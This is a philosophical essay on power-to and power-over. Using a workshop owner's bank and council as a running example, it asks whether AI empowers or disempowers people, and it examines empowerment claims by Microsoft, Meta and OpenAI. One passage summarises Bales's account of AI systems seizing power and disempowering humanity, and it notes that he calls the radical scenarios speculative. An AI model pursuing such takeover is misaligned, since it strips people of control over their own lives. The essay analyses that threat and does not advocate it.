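# Power-to and power-over: judging whether AI empowers or disempowers people

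## Two senses of power, and how AI can move them apart

Political theorists distinguish power-to from power-over. A person has power-to when she can do things, such as build a house or win an election. She has power-over when she can get other people to do what they would not otherwise have done. Both matter for judging how AI affects people, because a person can gain one while losing the other.

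Imagine a woman who runs a small furniture workshop. She used to pay a solicitor for each supply contract, and she went without software she could not afford. Now she uses an AI model to draft the contracts and has written her own stock-keeping program with it. Meanwhile, her bank decides on her overdraft with a scoring model, the firms her son applies to use software to sort applications, and her town council sets business rates by following a system's recommendations that no councillor can explain. She can do more than before, but she is also subject to more decisions that she cannot influence. People who sell AI tools tend to talk about her new abilities. Proponents of the gradual disempowerment thesis worry about the decisions she cannot influence, because they think people could lose their influence over institutions step by step as AI takes over the work inside them.

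### Power over people

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the definition that Parietti's *On the Concept of Power* (2015) still treats as standard. An actor A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl reached this definition by comparing two men in a street. One stands on a corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right, which they would have done anyway, so he has no power over them. The other is a policeman at a junction, who has power over the drivers because he sends them left or right when most would have gone straight on.

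Dahl then turned the comparison into a number. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and *p*₂ the probability that B responds in that way if A does not. The amount of A's power over B, for that response and that means, is

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred, *M* is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, *M* is 0.98. The figure means little unless we also know what resources A draws on (here, a teacher's right to fail a student), how A uses them (the threat) and which responses they affect (holiday reading, and perhaps nothing else in Jones's life).

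This definition is strict. When the workshop owner's bank refuses her an overdraft, it withholds something from her but does not yet get her to do anything. If she turns down large orders because she knows they would lower her score, the bank has changed what she does, and one could in principle estimate by how much. Dahl limited the relation to human actors, among whom he counted groups, offices and states, so the scoring model is one of the bank's resources rather than a party to the relation.

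Dahl's critics thought he had looked for power in too few places. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed to people who keep a grievance from ever coming up for decision, and Steven Lukes to people who shape what others want, so that no conflict arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) points out that all of them still thought of power as something A has over B. Their debate, which ran from 1957 to the mid-1970s, therefore barely covered cases like the workshop owner's contracts, where she gets something done without anyone else having to give way.

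### Power to act

Hanna Pitkin, an American political theorist, allowed for such cases in her book *Wittgenstein and Justice* (1972). In a passage that the blog Social Theory Applied reproduces, she wrote that one man's power over others is relational. He may also have power to do something by himself, and "that power is not relational at all". Other people may be involved if the act is social or political, but they need not be.

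Pitkin drew this distinction by looking at how people use the word "power", a method she took from the later philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein. If speakers build up the concept from the phrases in which the word occurs, "power to" and "power over" may express different ideas, and Pitkin thought they do. The difference between the phrases would hardly matter if "power" were simply a label for certain phenomena, because both would then contain the same idea. She also looked at two related words, the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both of which mean "to be able".

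*Pitkin's Wittgenstein*, by Bin Abdul Aziz, describes Pitkin doing something similar with "justice". In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that justice is each person doing what is fitting for them, and Thrasymachus says that it is whatever serves the powerful. Pitkin reads them as answering different questions, with Socrates explaining what the word means and Thrasymachus reporting what sort of thing people apply it to. Two people who disagree about whether AI has empowered the workshop owner could easily both be right in the same way, if one is talking about her contracts and the other about her bank.

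Parietti warns against making too much of the English preposition, noting that Italian has *potere di*, which is closer to "power of" than to "power to". In both languages, though, a statement of power-over is incomplete until it names somebody who is under the power, while many statements of power-to are complete without that. Haugaard (2010), in *Power*, carries the Wittgensteinian approach further. He treats power as a family of overlapping concepts with no common essence, and judges each by its usefulness as a tool. On that view, the distinction between power-to and power-over is worth keeping only if it helps people see something they would otherwise miss.

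The distinction was useful to political scientists because they disagreed about whether power was good or bad. The psychologist Sik Hung Ng, whom Social Theory Applied quotes, found that theorists who stressed consensus wrote about power-to, while those who stressed conflict wrote about power-over. Having both terms lets us say that a tenants' union has gained power by organising without implying that it now dominates anybody. Ekström and Stevanovic (2023), in *Conversation analysis and power*, still present power-to and power-over as the two basic forms that social theory recognises. Lukes complained in 1974 that talk of power-to hides conflict, and with it the main reason for studying power. By 2005 he had come to see power as a capacity, but his complaint is a fair warning about AI. Someone could list many things that people can now do with a language model without ever asking who decides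 what happens to those people.

Peter Morriss gives the fullest account of power-to in his book *Power* (second edition, 2002). For Morriss, power is a capacity "to effect outcomes" (quoted in Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power*, 2023). To effect something is to bring it about, whereas to affect something is to alter it in some way. *What is Power?* (2023), a set of study notes from Fair Start Movement, gives the examples of affecting that Morriss took from earlier writers. A man who carelessly shows a full wallet affects the thief who then robs him, and a financier whose bankruptcy ruins thousands of savers affects them all, but nobody would call either of these an exercise of power.

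Morriss also borrowed a thought experiment about a machine whose owner can press a button to make rain fall within six hours. The question is whether she has the power to make rain on a day when it was going to rain anyway. Morriss replied that this depends on why one asks. For a gardener who wants to be certain that the plants will get water, the answer is yes, because the machine guarantees it. Dahl's subtraction, if applied to weather instead of people, would give zero for the same day, since the rain was coming anyway. The answers differ because Dahl's number measures the difference an actor makes, while Morriss's definition concerns what an actor can secure.

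Theorists still disagree about whether power over people is just one kind of power to act, as Morriss holds, or whether both phrases describe aspects of the same social facts, as Pansardi argues in *Power to and power over* (2012).

### Power that nobody is using

Power in either sense is a disposition, so somebody can have it without using it. A pianist still has the ability to play after she closes the lid. In his later work, Lukes called power "a potentiality, not an actuality". Morriss and others use the term "exercise fallacy" for the error of recognizing power only where somebody is visibly using it.

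The error is easiest to make about power-over. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Fair Start Movement quotes, describes a slave whose master happens to be kind and never interferes. The slave does as he likes but still has a master. Similarly, a bank that has approved all the workshop owner's requests may have a good deal of power over her if it could refuse the next one at will and she has nowhere else to go.

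This makes evidence harder to find. Counting the bank's past refusals, or listing the programs the owner has written, isn't enough to establish what either could do. One has to find out what would happen if the bank chose to refuse, or if she tried something harder. This reasoning has a limit. Ekström and Stevanovic insist that capacities exist even when nobody activates them, but they also cite the political theorist Jeffrey Isaac's remark that a social power nobody ever exercises can hardly be said to exist. It is reasonable to be suspicious of a right of appeal that no customer has ever managed to use.

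Parietti has a more basic objection. "Can" means much the same as "has the power to", so defining A's power as what A can do assumes the notion it should explain. This seems right as a point about definitions. It matters less when assessing a particular case, because we can find out which outcomes somebody can bring about without first having a theory of the word "can".

### Control is also a power to do something

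The two senses of power do not match the two halves of the workshop owner's story, capability and control, because control can also be power-to. Suppose that she and a few hundred neighbours could once vote out a councillor and get the business rates changed. They could bring about an outcome, which is what Morriss means by power. One of his examples is the Prime Minister's power to dissolve Parliament, a power that the American President lacks. The decision binds a whole country, and people naturally describe it as a power to do something. Pitkin also allowed for this when she said that power-to may involve other people.

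Abizadeh's definition of social power covers both senses. Within a given social structure, an agent's social power is her capacity to bring about certain outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others, though either group may be empty. When the owner votes on the rates, she has the assistance of neighbours who vote with her and faces resistance from those who vote against her. When she drafts a contract with AI, the firm that supplies the model assists her and almost nobody resists.

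A person's *capability* is what she can do for her own ends, with or without AI. *Shared control* is the share that a person or group has in deciding outcomes that bind many people. Both are forms of power-to. *Power-over* is the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, such as the bank's hold on the owner. Shared control is different from power-over but can bring some with it, since a majority that sets the rates also makes the minority pay them.

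The residents' control over the council can weaken without anyone else gaining control. The councillors follow the system's recommendations out of habit, and the company that sells it has no view about business rates in that town. An investigator who mistakenly equated control with power-over would look for someone who had gained it, find nobody, and might conclude that the residents had lost nothing.

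### Offset, hide or cause

Anyone assessing a case like the workshop owner's has to answer three questions about what she has become more able to do and what control she has lost. Her losses of control include having less say in shared decisions and being more exposed to other people's power.

To say that the gains offset the losses, one needs a way to weigh contracts and computer programs against a vote on business rates. Dahl ran into trouble with a much easier comparison, between two cases of power-over. He could get ten students to turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon with near certainty, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He asked which of them had more power and concluded that the question had no answer unless one was ready to treat the two relationships as comparable, because there is no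 valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale.

The gains may hide the losses, because the owner sees her contracts every week but votes only every few years and may never learn how the bank arrived at her score. If asked whether AI had given her more power, she might well sincerely say yes. Lukes argued that people's lack of a grievance does not prove that they have consented, since they may be unable to see or imagine an alternative.

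Do the gains *cause* the losses? If every applicant can produce fifty polished letters in an evening, employers may buy software to sort them, and the applicants' new ability will have helped bring in the system that judges them. But cheap AI might have led to the letters and the sorting software separately, and then taking away the writing tools would not bring back human readers. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A hidden loss can still be small compared with the gain, and a gain can cause a loss that everyone expects and accepts.

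## What a claim of empowerment has to show

Most claims that a technology empowers people come from its suppliers. The people who make these claims rarely say which sense of power they mean, so an assessor has to infer it from what they promise, to whom, and what they leave out.

### Four promises

The American writer Stewart Brand made the promise before personal computers existed. In the first Whole Earth Catalog (1968), a guide to books and tools, he complained about "remotely done power and glory", by which he meant that of government, big business, formal education and the church. He also saw "a realm of intimate, personal power" developing, in which individuals could educate themselves, shape their own surroundings and share the adventure with anyone interested. He made this promise to any reader who could pay for the goods in the catalog, which included kerosene lamps and a beekeeping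 manual.

Brand offered readers no way to influence what government or big business did. He may well have left this out on purpose. His opening pages quote the designer Buckminster Fuller, whose ideas he credited with starting the catalogue. Fuller thought political and social reform could not rid society of its "obsolete games", which people would give up only when happier and more interesting ones came along. But the new personal power still relied on remote power, because Brand listed only items that readers could easily get by mail, and in 1968 the American post was a department of the federal government.

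Microsoft's mission statement makes a broader promise, to "empower every person and every organization on the planet to achieve more". In *Nadella sets out Microsoft agenda in internal memo*, Darrow (2015) reported that chief executive Satya Nadella had told employees this was their job, and remarked that Microsoft's chief executives were known for "ambitious-but-vague" pronouncements. The vagueness matters when two of these people or organizations want opposite things. For example, a bank and a workshop owner who borrows from it could both achieve more with Microsoft's software, but the bank might do so by rejecting her loan applications faster.

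Microsoft's web page *We empower the world* adds commitments on economic opportunity, trust, fundamental rights and sustainability. Nadella has also conceded that "great technology alone is not enough", because too many of its benefits have not reached the people who need them. His point concerns who gets the benefits, but neither he nor the web page offers people a say in how Microsoft, or an organisation using its software, treats them.

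Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is more specific in *Personal Superintelligence*, an open letter he signed in July 2025 about AI that would surpass human abilities. He wants everyone to have one that "helps you achieve your goals", makes you a better friend and lets you become the person you aspire to be. Others in the industry, he writes, want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work, leaving humanity to live on "a dole of its output". So he does address who will direct AI, and says each person will direct their own. He doesn't say what users could do if they disliked the rules Meta set for it. He also doesn't mention how Meta makes its money, which Fortune (2025) pointed out is almost entirely from advertising.

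OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, comes closer to promising both capability and control. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), lists "empowerment" and "democratization" separately. He says empowerment means that users can accomplish increasingly valuable tasks. Democratization means that everyone has access to AI and that key decisions about it are made through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". He adds that OpenAI may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", so it might restrict what users can do to protect society.

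OpenAI published a newer statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, in November 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it appeared under the names of Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company. They want AI to "maximize human empowerment" and propose limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. But "people" and "humanity" can stay in control while most individuals have no control. If a few hundred officials and executives could switch off every AI system, humanity would be in control in one sense, but the workshop owner would have no more say over her business rates than before. Altman recognises the danger of a handful of companies holding power, but neither OpenAI document names a procedure for ordinary users to vote on a rule or appeal against a decision.

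### What theorists count as becoming empowered

Theorists of empowerment start from people who are under somebody else's power. The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who taught adults to read, thought that oppressed people had to develop *critical consciousness*, which means learning to see their situation as something that other people made and that they can change, and acting on what they see. Reading helps with this, but somebody who learns to read only so that she can follow instructions is not empowered in Freire's sense. By the same standard, the workshop owner would have to find out why her council follows a system that no councillor can explain, and try to change it. An AI model could help her do both, but having the model doesn't mean that she has done either.

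Jo Rowlands, a development researcher, distinguished four kinds of power: over, to, with and within. The first two roughly match the pair Pitkin separated. As Galiè and Farnworth (2019) explain in *Power through*, researchers now commonly use *power with* to mean the power that comes from people organising and acting as a group on a shared concern, and *power within* to mean a change in someone's consciousness that gives her the confidence to act.

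The companies mostly promise power-to, and Zuckerberg's talk of personal growth adds something like power-within. Power-with hardly appears, because each customer gets a separate assistant. That omission is serious if Zheng (2022) is right, in *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below*, that organising is often the main power available to people with little money or influence. She defines "solidarity from below" as the collective ability of "otherwise powerless people" to organise themselves for transformative social change. For example, two hundred small firms that threaten to leave a bank together may get terms that none of them could get alone, even with a better-written letter.

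The economist Naila Kabeer defines empowerment as people gaining the ability to make important life choices that they previously could not make. A wealthy man who gets a better assistant can do more, but he is not empowered by this definition because he could already make those choices. Microsoft also could not empower "every person", because some people were never disempowered.

Kabeer also separates resources, agency and achievements. The workshop owner's AI subscription is a resource. She has agency if she can set a goal, such as getting the bank to reconsider her score, and act on it. If the bank reconsiders, that is an achievement. Having one of these does not guarantee the next. She might have the subscription but no time to use it, or she might send a strong complaint that the bank ignores.

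Galiè and Farnworth found a case in which gaining a resource left people less secure. In 2017 they interviewed 24 women and 24 men who kept dairy animals in Tanzania, as part of a project to increase milk production. Five of the women said their incomes had risen and they relied less on their husbands, which they first saw as a step towards empowerment. Their husbands then contributed less to household expenses, and three left. The women became the main or only providers for their families, were more exposed to food shortages, and felt more disempowered than before. Five cases are too few to show how often this happens, but an evaluator who recorded only the women's incomes would have called the project a success and missed how their husbands reacted.

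Amy Allen, an American philosopher, is mainly interested in power-to as the capacity to act despite the power that others have over you. Her emphasis differs from that of Pitkin, who pointed out that a person can have power to do something by herself. Nobody tries to stop the workshop owner from writing stock-keeping software, so we can infer little from her new ability about her power relative to the bank. If she can now get the bank's refusal overturned, or take her business elsewhere, she has gained the kind of power that concerns Allen.

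All four theorists would therefore ask about more than a person's access to a tool. Freire would ask what she has come to understand and do, Rowlands whether she can act with others, Kabeer whether she has choices she didn't have before, and Allen whether she can act against those who have power over her.

### What the technologists get right

The workshop owner, who now drafts her own contracts, has gained something. How much AI adds in general has to be measured, but cheap tools clearly can give people expertise that only richer people could buy before. Zuckerberg makes this case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a longer letter from August 2026, where he says that students will get extra help of a kind now available only to those "whose parents can pay". A theory that reserved the word "power" for political struggle would leave out this gain.

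Zuckerberg also argues that there is no single objective answer to what makes the best life, so people should decide for themselves what matters in their own lives. Theorists can be too quick to overrule those decisions. Some of Galiè and Farnworth's Tanzanian interviewees, men as well as women, said a woman could be empowered without having the final say in her household. They thought having the final say would conflict with being a good wife. A researcher who measured empowerment by who makes the decisions would classify such a woman as disempowered, even if she considered herself empowered.

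I don't think this settles the matter in favour of taking every answer at face value.

Galiè and Farnworth conclude that the women had less opportunity than the men to realise their capacities. They also found that people at first said their households followed local custom, and admitted to exceptions only after long conversations. An assessor can respect people's goals and still ask whether they could have pursued different ones.

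Zuckerberg's boldest argument, in Meta's 2026 letter, is that capability will produce control if enough people have it. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better representation. He expects people with such tools to check the power of businesses and governments in the same way.

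The example depends on a court, where both sides get a hearing and a judge has to decide between them. If the workshop owner's bank owes her no hearing about her overdraft, even a brilliant lawyer has nowhere to argue her case. The lawyers might not be equally good, either. Zuckerberg proposes a free service, with an auction for people who want to pay for more computing power, and a bank could presumably outbid most of its customers. PPC Land, a site that covers online advertising, notes that he doesn't give the auction's terms or discuss what happens while access is broad but unequal.

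### Four questions to put to any claim

The promises and the theories together suggest four questions:

1. *Which outcomes can people now bring about?* The answer should be specific enough for somebody to check. "Achieve more" is not.
2. *Against whose resistance?* Drafting a contract and overturning a bank's refusal are both outcomes, but only the second requires the owner to prevail over someone. Resistance can also come from custom. *Power and Empowerment Meet Resistance* (2016), a review of research on power, found that scholars and activists tend to find coercion by particular agents easier to deal with than power that works through norms and culture.
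3. *Who can revoke the power?* Pettit's slave does as he likes only while his master allows it. A customer may be in a similar position if a supplier can withdraw a tool at will and she has no substitute.
4. *What say do people have in the rules?* This covers the rules for the tool and the rules of any institution that uses such tools to make decisions about them.

Meta's 2025 letter is a good test because Zuckerberg says more than Microsoft does about what people will gain. Most of the outcomes he lists belong to a person's own life, such as friendships, adventures and creative projects. He also says that people will be able to improve the world in the directions they choose, but gives no example of how. In the 2026 letter, he gives examples that one could check. He writes that his eight-year-old daughter can produce videos in an evening that would once have taken him months or been impossible.

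Nobody resists any of this, and the only opposition in the 2025 letter comes from rival companies with a different plan for AI. A harder case would be a user who wants to spend less time on Instagram, where Meta sells advertising. Zuckerberg promises in the 2026 letter that Meta's agents will help each person achieve "their goals, not ours", and that a private mode will keep even Meta from seeing their information. These promises are relevant to the conflict, but as PPC Land observes, he never mentions advertising, so readers can't tell what an agent would do when a user's goal costs Meta money.

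An agent that runs on Meta's computers works only as long as Meta keeps it running, so Meta can revoke the power the agent gives people. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source", and in 2026 that it would soon resume releasing some open models. If people can download a model and run it on their own machines, Meta can't easily take it back. Such releases would make part of the gain more secure, at least for people with suitable computers.

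In the 2025 letter, Zuckerberg offers users no say in the rules. In the 2026 letter, he accepts that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This puts a check on the chief executive, although he acknowledges that Meta is "a founder-controlled company". Users still get no vote on the criteria and no way to challenge an agent's price or the limits on what it will do for them. They can stop using the agent, but that gives them little influence if they rely on it and have no good alternative.

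## Stating whose power is meant and over what outcome

Nobody can test the sentence "AI empowers people" as it stands, because it leaves open which people it is about, what they can now bring about and who might stop them. Abizadeh's definition of social power has a place for each of these, and one can write it as a sentence to fill in:

*In context c, agent V can effect outcome O with the help of agents X, despite the resistance of agents Y.*

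### One refusal, written out

Suppose the scoring model at the workshop owner's bank has turned down her request for a larger overdraft, and a friend tells her that AI has given people like her the power to fight back. The friend's claim, written out, might look like this:

- *c*: The bank lets customers ask for a review within thirty days, and gives its reasons only as codes from a standard list. The owner pays for an AI model by the month.
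- *V*: The owner, acting alone.
- *O*: The bank reverses the refusal before she has to buy timber for her next large order.
- *X*: The firm that supplies the AI model, and her accountant, who checks the figures.
- *Y*: The bank's credit staff, who would rather not reopen decisions.

This version could turn out to be false, and an investigator could test it by helping some customers in the owner's position ask for reviews and counting how many refusals the bank reverses in time. The friend may have meant an easier outcome, such as sending a letter that the bank has to answer, which would be a different *O* and would probably give a different result.

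An assessor can easily leave the AI supplier out of *X* by treating the model as part of the context, like the electricity supply. The owner's new power then looks like hers alone, even though the supplier could raise its price or withdraw the service. An assessor who lists the supplier under *X* is less likely to forget this. *X* can also include people who never agreed to help. Abizadeh recognises power with others through strategic and non-strategic coordination as well as joint intentional action, so customers who complain to the bank for their own reasons may still be helping the owner.

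Small details of *c* can matter a lot. *Power, Capability and Ableness* (Dowding 2008) mentions studies of American state supreme courts in which decisions went with the first voters more often when judges voted in order of seniority than when they voted in reverse or random order. A recommendation on business rates might similarly sway a council that hears it before any councillor has spoken, even though every councillor still has a vote.

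### People who do not resist

The philosopher Niko Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this formula makes all of an agent's power social. It does so because Abizadeh lets both *X* and *Y* be empty. A woman who can lift a spade in her own garden needs nobody's help and faces nobody's resistance, so under the formula she seems to have social power over the spade's position. Pitkin would have called this a plain case of non-relational power.

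Abizadeh could reply that the context makes the difference, because he defines power within a social structure. But the woman in the garden also lives in a society, with a bank and a council, and that hardly makes lifting a spade an exercise of social power.

Kolodny's amendment keeps the helpers in the definition but replaces the resisters with "patients". He defines *V*'s social power as her capacity to effect *O* with the assistance of *X*, "thereby affecting patients Y". Patients are the people *V* affects by bringing about the outcome, whether or not they resist. Morriss had distinguished effecting from affecting to say what power is. Kolodny still treats power as centrally a capacity to effect outcomes, but uses affecting to explain what makes it social.

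The change is useful for AI because many people don't resist a system they have never heard of. If the council follows its software and raises rates on small workshops, and no owner knows enough to object, an assessor using Abizadeh's formula could correctly leave *Y* empty. The description of the decision would then leave out the owners, who pay the higher rates. Kolodny's amendment keeps them in the description as patients.

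Resistance still matters, because the bank's reluctance makes overturning a refusal harder than drafting a contract. An assessor can record both the people who resist and the people affected.

### When a right to appeal is worth little

Morriss distinguishes a person's ability, which is what she could do under suitable conditions, from her ableness, which is what she can do under actual conditions. Dowding disagrees with Morriss about much else, but thinks this distinction matters for measuring what people are capable of.

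Suppose the law entitles the workshop owner to have a person review the bank's decision. She uses her AI model to work out that the bank has counted a loan she repaid last year, and to write a clear letter about it. She has the ability to win, because any reviewer who read the letter and could change the score would side with her. But if the bank gives its reviewers four minutes a case and no authority to change scores, she lacks the ableness, and her overdraft stays the same despite the better letter.

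The political philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar point about work in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*. A modern capitalist state forbids slavery, so everyone has the right to work for nobody. But "the power matching this right is differentially enjoyed", because most people cannot live without an employer. Likewise, two customers may have the same right to a review, but only one may know a manager who can reopen the file.

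A right of appeal can be useful even if few appeals succeed. If the bank refused only customers who could not repay, nearly all appeals ought to fail. A better test would use appeals that ought to succeed. An auditor could plant errors in a sample of files, submit appeals that point them out, and count the corrections. If reviewers corrected none of them, the right would be worth very little, however well customers wrote their appeals.

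One still has to decide which conditions count as holding. The owner has surely not lost a power because her AI model is offline for an hour. Dowding notes that when we call an ordinary object fragile, we mean at the temperatures at which we handle it, although a physicist would have to specify the temperature. It seems reasonable to judge the owner's power in the conditions she normally meets, and to list those conditions under *c*.

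### Each, all and together

Cohen also devised a thought experiment about a locked room, which Andreas Schmidt's *Does collective unfreedom matter?* examines in detail. Ten people are in a room with one locked door and one key. Any of them can use the key to leave, but a gaoler has rigged the door to let only one person out, after which nobody inside can open it again. Cohen assumes that no one leaves. Each of the ten is therefore free to leave, although they are not free to leave as a group. He used the room to answer people who say that workers under capitalism are free because any one of them could rise out of the working class.

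People can easily make the same mistake about AI. Suppose the bank lends a fixed sum every quarter to the 50 small firms with the best applications. Any one firm may get into the top 50 by using an AI model to improve its application. If all 200 applicants do this, still only 50 get loans, but all 200 have paid for the model. If the bank instead lends to every firm that meets a fixed standard, all 200 might gain. So the definition of *O* has to include how many people can have the outcome at once. Dowding similarly argues that the power of money depends on how much of it other people have.

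A limit on how many people can do something at once doesn't always reduce their power. The philosopher John Gray, whom Schmidt quotes, pointed out that telephone subscribers can't all use the system at the same time, and nobody thinks this makes them unfree. Schmidt therefore looks for what else is wrong with Cohen's room. He compares it with a room that all ten prisoners can leave one after another. Counting each prisoner's options gives roughly the same total for both rooms, since each prisoner can leave either one. But in Cohen's room, anyone who leaves takes away the freedom of the other nine, who can't undo it. A telephone subscriber has no such power over anyone. The bank's fixed sum falls between these cases, because a firm that wins a loan may deprive another firm of that loan but not of everything it has.

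A group may also be able to do something together and still predictably fail to do it. Dowding complains that Morriss neglects this collective action problem, and argues that strategic considerations belong in the concept of power. Suppose the bank would cut its charges if 150 of its 200 small customers seriously threatened to leave. The cut would save each of the 200 firms £1,000 a year, and joining the threat would cost a firm £300 in time and fees. An owner's choice affects the outcome only if exactly 149 others join. If she expects fewer to join, she has reason to think her £300 would be wasted, and if she expects more, she has reason to think the charges will fall without her. Each owner may well wait for the others, and then they all go on paying the higher charges, although a successful threat would have left even those who joined it £700 better off.

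These firms have power over the charges in the sense that they could change them if they were better organised, but the bank has little reason to worry about them as they are. AI might help them organise, for example through a service that collected pledges which took effect only when 150 firms had signed. No firm would then risk making the threat alone, though each might still be tempted to let others sign. An assessor who looked only at what each owner could do with her own AI model would miss this gain.

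### Three kinds of loss

A statement of what someone gains needs a matching statement of what she may lose. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. He writes about AI systems that seize power for themselves, and he thinks the arguments for expecting the most radical results are speculative. His distinctions are still useful for the workshop owner if a bank or a council replaces the AI system.

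*Incapacitation* is a loss of the power to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming social connections and finding meaning. Assessing it means measuring capability. Bales means large losses, but an assessor can use the same scale for small losses and for gains, such as the owner's contracts.

Bales defines *disenfranchisement* as humanity losing the influence it would otherwise have over the decisions that shape civilisation. The nearest thing to measure is shared control, but his definition needs narrowing first because it concerns the human species as a whole. Under it, humanity keeps its influence even if one human dictator decides everything. The residents of the owner's town could also lose all their say over business rates without humanity being any more disenfranchised. An assessor therefore has to ask what share a particular person or group has in a particular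 decision.

Bales's third form is *domination*, or illegitimate power-over. He borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players without disempowering them. It is harder to say where legitimacy ends. On one view Allen describes, power over someone is domination unless the holder exercises it for that person's benefit. On another, it is enough that the person does benefit. Banks lend for profit, so the first view, unlike the second, implies that a bank dominates even borrowers who benefit from their loans.

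An assessor can measure *exposure* to others' power-over first and leave the dispute about legitimacy until later. Schmidt, drawing on Pettit, argues that the strength of B's hold over A depends on which of A's options B can interfere with, how effectively B can interfere, and how far anyone controls B's power. His example of control is a friend who might visit. You can shut the door before she comes in, make her leave if she overstays, or call the police if she breaks in while you are on holiday. In the owner's case, the assessor would ask whether she can move her account before the bank acts, whether a review suspends the bank's decision, and whether a regulator can fine the bank later.

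The owner's exposure to the bank counts even if the bank has always been generous, as with Pettit's slave. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) traces the ideal of not depending on another's will to Roman thinkers. Kolodny has challenged the role that Pettit and other republicans give this independence. But one can record how exposed the owner is without deciding whether that makes her less free.

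The three losses need separate measures because one can occur without the others. Bales imagines people who keep the Earth and live well on it while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. These people have lost their influence over most of civilisation but are not incapacitated. He also suggests that wealthy AI systems might gain power over people by employing them, which could improve those people's daily lives. A gain in power-to for AI systems also need not be a loss for humans.

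### Compared with what?

Brian Barry, quoted in *Power and Luck* (2012), defined an individual's power as the "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction that individual desires. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement also refers to influence that humans would otherwise have. Applying either definition requires saying what would have happened otherwise, and different answers can lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI empowers or disempowers people.

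Suppose that before the bank adopted AI, a customer it had refused by mistake had a 20 per cent chance of getting a manager to change the decision. Now the bank uses a scoring model, she uses an AI model to write her appeal, and her chance is 30 per cent. If the bank kept the scoring model but gave a trained reviewer the authority to correct it, her chance would rise to 60 per cent. Her chance is therefore ten percentage points higher than it was before AI, but thirty points lower than it would be with the reviewer. A spokesman for the bank and a campaigner against it could each cite a different one of these figures, and both would be accurate.

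The present without AI would also differ from the time before AI. Perhaps the council used to explain its business rates at a public meeting, then lost half its finance staff to budget cuts and bought the software because nobody was left to do the work. Residents would have less say than they had five years ago, but without the software the council might have copied last year's rates with no discussion. Someone who compares only before and after would blame the software for the effects of the budget cuts. Barry's wording avoids this mistake because "otherwise" refers to what would have happened without the software.

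One can find out what AI itself has done to the owner's power by comparing her position with what it would be today without AI. Judging how the bank has chosen to use AI requires a comparison with another arrangement that the bank could feasibly have adopted. Without the feasibility requirement, a critic could always imagine a perfect arrangement and describe every real customer as disempowered. The best evidence of feasibility would be another bank that already lets its reviewers change scores and still makes money from small overdrafts.

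## Whether power over people is one kind of power to act

Anyone who has listed the workshop owner's gains and losses will want to combine them in one account. Whether this makes sense seems to depend on whether they are the same kind of thing. If power over people is one kind of power to act, they are. If it is something else, subtracting her losses from her gains looks like subtracting litres from metres. Theorists debated this question directly in the *Journal of Political Power* in 2012.

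### Power-over as a part of power-to

Morriss and Dowding both treat power-over as part of power-to. When the policeman in Dahl's example sends drivers to the left, he brings about an outcome, just as a builder does when she puts up a fence. The only difference is that his outcome is what other people do. Dowding, as quoted in *Power and Luck*, defines social power as an ability to bring about outcomes by deliberately changing other people's incentives, so anyone with social power also has outcome power. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, defines an agent's power by the outcomes the agent can voluntarily determine, and counts the shaping of social relations among them.

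On this view, every case of power-over is also a case of power-to. A list of what the bank can do would include "make small firms turn down large orders" as well as "open a branch in Leeds". But many cases of power-to are not power-over. The workshop owner, for example, can write a stock-keeping program without getting anybody to do anything they would not otherwise have done.

### Whether anyone acts alone

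Pansardi rejects Pitkin's claim that a person's power to do something need not involve anyone else. In *Power to and power over*, she argues that power-to also refers to social relations, so power-to and power-over describe the same category of social facts and are two aspects of a single concept. Ekström and Stevanovic quote her as saying that both consist in changing somebody's incentives and obtaining an outcome. Suppose the workshop owner gets a timber merchant to deliver oak at a fixed price. In this single transaction, she obtains the oak, which sounds like power-to, by giving the merchant a reason to deliver it, which is closer to power-over.

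The stock-keeping program is a harder case for Pansardi because the owner wrote it by herself. But she could write it only because other people let her. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, similarly observes that a person in a society can lift boulders partly because nobody else is disposed to stop her, which may depend on who owns the land. The owner's program depends on the firm that supplies her AI model, and on nobody having both the right and the wish to take her computer away.

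Pansardi also uses one of Dowding's own definitions to argue against him. Dowding defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, taken across all the possible worlds that differ from ours only in what other people prefer. If the owner can get a loan today because the branch manager favors furniture makers, she gets nothing in a world where he prefers bakers, so Dowding would call her more lucky than powerful. To have much power over the outcome, she would have to get the loan in many of the worlds where the manager would rather refuse. Pansardi points out that this is a capacity to override somebody's preferences, and concludes that outcome power is equivalent to social power.

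This argument is good for loans but weaker for things that hardly anyone else cares about, such as how the owner planes a plank. One can count everyone who might conceivably take the plane from her, but then the conclusion follows from the decision to count them.

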